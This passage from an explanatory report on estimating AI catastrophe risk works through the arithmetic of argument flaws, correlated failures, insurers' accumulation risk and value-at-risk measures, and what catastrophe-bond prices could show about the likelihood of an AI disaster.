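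Experts who understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons are also scarce, so some researchers have tried using language models to simulate them. Jackson and colleagues cite studies in which the models' estimates were consistent and plausible, but other studies found a bias towards well-documented subjects. Simulated experts also share training data. If their errors were as strongly correlated as those of the three AI forecasters in the previous section (0.77), any number of them would be equivalent to at most 1.3 independent experts. A language model used to estimate the risks of language models may also share the weaknesses it is supposed to assess.

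### When the argument itself is wrong

A very low estimate is only as reliable as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) made this point in *Probing the Improbable*, which discusses whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could destroy the Earth. The probability of a disaster has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(argument sound) × P(disaster, if sound) + P(argument flawed) × P(disaster, if flawed)

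Suppose a model puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is wrong, and the risk is 1% if it is. The total is

0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

or about 11 in a million. Ten of the 11 come from the possibility that the model is wrong. A more elaborate version that lowered the model's figure to one in a billion would reduce the total only to ten in a million, while halving the chance of a flaw would reduce it to six. The analyst should therefore spend the next month looking for mistakes.

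The effect is larger for joint failures, because assuming independence makes their estimated probability so small. In the first section, that assumption gave a one in ten billion chance of all five developers failing. If there is a 1% chance that the assumption is wrong, and a 0.1% chance of all five failing when it is, the total probability is about one in 100,000, which is 100,000 times the original estimate.

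A second argument for safety helps if its flaws are independent of the first one's. Suppose two models both estimate the risk at one in a million, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million, and the total risk stays close to one in a million. If a tenth of each model's chance of error comes from a shared source, such as the same faulty test data, the total risk roughly doubles to two in a million.

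The weak point of this reasoning is that it needs an estimate of the risk if the model is wrong, which the model can't provide. In the first example, assuming a risk of 10% instead of 1% would raise the total to about 101 in a million, and assuming one in a million would leave it at one in a million. The argument therefore shows that an analyst who reports one in a million also needs a defensible estimate of the risk if the model is wrong, but not that every low estimate is too low.

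### How insurers treat correlated AI losses

Insurers' behaviour is another source of evidence, because they must either price a risk or decline it. Many are declining to cover AI risks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites a 2025 analysis which found that generative AI failed three of the nine criteria insurers use to judge whether a risk is insurable, and strained five more.

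Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026 and is considering more for AI agents, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, called such exclusions a backward step that would lead to more disputes. More than 90% of the AI risk that insurers cover is "silent", meaning that the policies neither mention nor exclude AI. Researchers can learn almost nothing about the risk of an AI catastrophe from the premiums for those policies, because most insurers never calculated it.

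Insurers offer little explicit cover for AI. Munich Re, which mainly insures other insurers, offers a policy against errors by AI models with a limit of up to $50 million, a twentieth of California's $1 billion threshold. The head of Testudo, a company that insures AI risks, said the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if it existed. The low limits don't show that insurers think a catastrophe is likely, because an insurer that had no idea of the probability would also cap its losses.

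One reason for caution is accumulation, in which a single cause leads to claims on many policies. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies with a limit of $50 million each, and each customer has a 0.1% yearly chance of claiming the full amount. The table compares independent claims with claims that all come from the failure of one AI model used by every customer.

| | Independent claims | One shared model |
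|---|---|---|
| Average yearly payout | $50 million | $50 million |
| Payout that 199 years in 200 don't exceed | $200 million | $0 |
| Average payout in the worst 1 in 200 years | $240 million | $10 billion |
| Largest possible payout | $50 billion | $50 billion |

The second row is what financial firms call value at risk. It is zero for the shared model because the failure happens only once in 1,000 years, so an insurer that relied on this measure would hold no capital against a $50 billion loss. The third row, expected shortfall, averages losses over the worst years and therefore includes this one. Perrier describes both measures and notes that critics fault value at risk for ignoring losses beyond its cut-off.

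RAND identifies five mechanisms through which AI could cause losses to accumulate across types of insurance. Even one incident can involve several types. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes a disputed money transfer that could lead to claims under crime, cyber and social-engineering cover. An insurer that checked each type of policy separately would miss the connection between these claims, much like the analyst who enters one supplier twice in a fault tree.

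Better testing would help only if it measured whether failures could affect many insured companies at once. Current tests don't measure this, according to an analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, covered in Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market*.

The best-known figure for an extreme loss comes from a report that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) wrote with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. It describes a catastrophe that causes about $100 billion in direct damage. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026), AIUC says the wider cost could reach trillions if insurers withdrew cover, businesses used less AI and investors left the industry. AIUC has a commercial interest in AI insurance, and some people in the industry see such warnings as part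 of a campaign to sell it.

The $100 billion figure is also a scenario for the size of a loss, not an estimate of its rate. Direct damage would average $1 billion a year if the catastrophe happened once in 100 years, but $10 million a year if it happened once in 10,000. An insurer can use the figure to check whether it would survive such a loss, but can't set a fair price without also estimating the rate.

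### What catastrophe-bond prices could reveal

A catastrophe bond transfers the risk of a disaster to investors. They put money into a fund and receive a yearly payment from whoever wants protection. If a specified event happens, they lose some or all of the money, which goes towards the damage. Insurers use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes, and AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes them for AI developers. If investors traded the bonds, the price might indicate how likely they think the event is.

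Investors demand more than their expected loss, because they dislike rare, large losses and uncertain odds. The proposal calculates the payment as

yearly payment = expected loss × (1 + risk multiple)

This calculation assumes an expected loss of 2% of the fund a year and a multiple of 4 to 6, which gives a yearly payment of 10% to 14% of the fund. Neither assumption is based on market prices. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the fund could hold $350 million to $500 million, at most 0.5% of AIUC's $100 billion scenario.

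To estimate the expected loss from a real price, an analyst would have to reverse the formula, which requires knowing the multiple. Past multiples for other catastrophe bonds were roughly 2 to 5, with higher values for unfamiliar risks. A payment of 12% could mean an expected loss of 4% with a multiple of 2, or 1.7% with a multiple of 6. If investors were so uncertain about AI that they demanded a multiple of 20, the same payment would mean an expected loss of 0.6%.

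The multiple would probably also be high because investors would lose money on the bond just as they lost money elsewhere. A hurricane in Florida barely affects most shares, but AI Frontiers expects an AI catastrophe to cause a sharp fall in the value of AI companies. If investors mind losing a dollar in such a year three times as much as in an ordinary year, they will treat a 1% risk as if it were 3%. AI Frontiers suggests that failure to sell the bonds at plausible prices could mean the risk is higher than developers assume. It could equally mean that investors dislike the timing of the losses or don't trust the definition of the event.

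The way a bond defines the event that triggers a payout limits what its price can measure. The trigger might be a court ruling, industry-wide losses above a certain total, or an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources. Each trigger would give a price for a different event, and none has to match an analyst's threshold for a catastrophe. Investors can lose only what they put in, so the price also wouldn't distinguish a $1 billion disaster from a $100 billion one. The price would reveal very little about the risk of a catastrophe that destroyed the financial system, because nobody could profit from having predicted it.

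An analyst could learn more about dependence by comparing the prices of several bonds than about the rate from any single price. Suppose each of five developers had its own bond, and another bond paid out if any of them had a catastrophe. If investors applied the same multiple of expected loss to every bond, the multiple would cancel out when the analyst divided one price by another. The industry bond would cost about 4.9 times as much as a single-developer bond if the risks were independent, and the same amount if they were entirely shared.

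Small amounts of sharing would be hard to detect this way. If a tenth of each developer's risk were shared, the ratio would fall only from 4.9 to 4.5, and ordinary price movements could easily hide the difference. A bond that paid out only when several developers failed from the same cause would measure the joint rate more directly. But somebody would have to decide whether the failures had the same cause, which was hard even for the 2026 break-ins.
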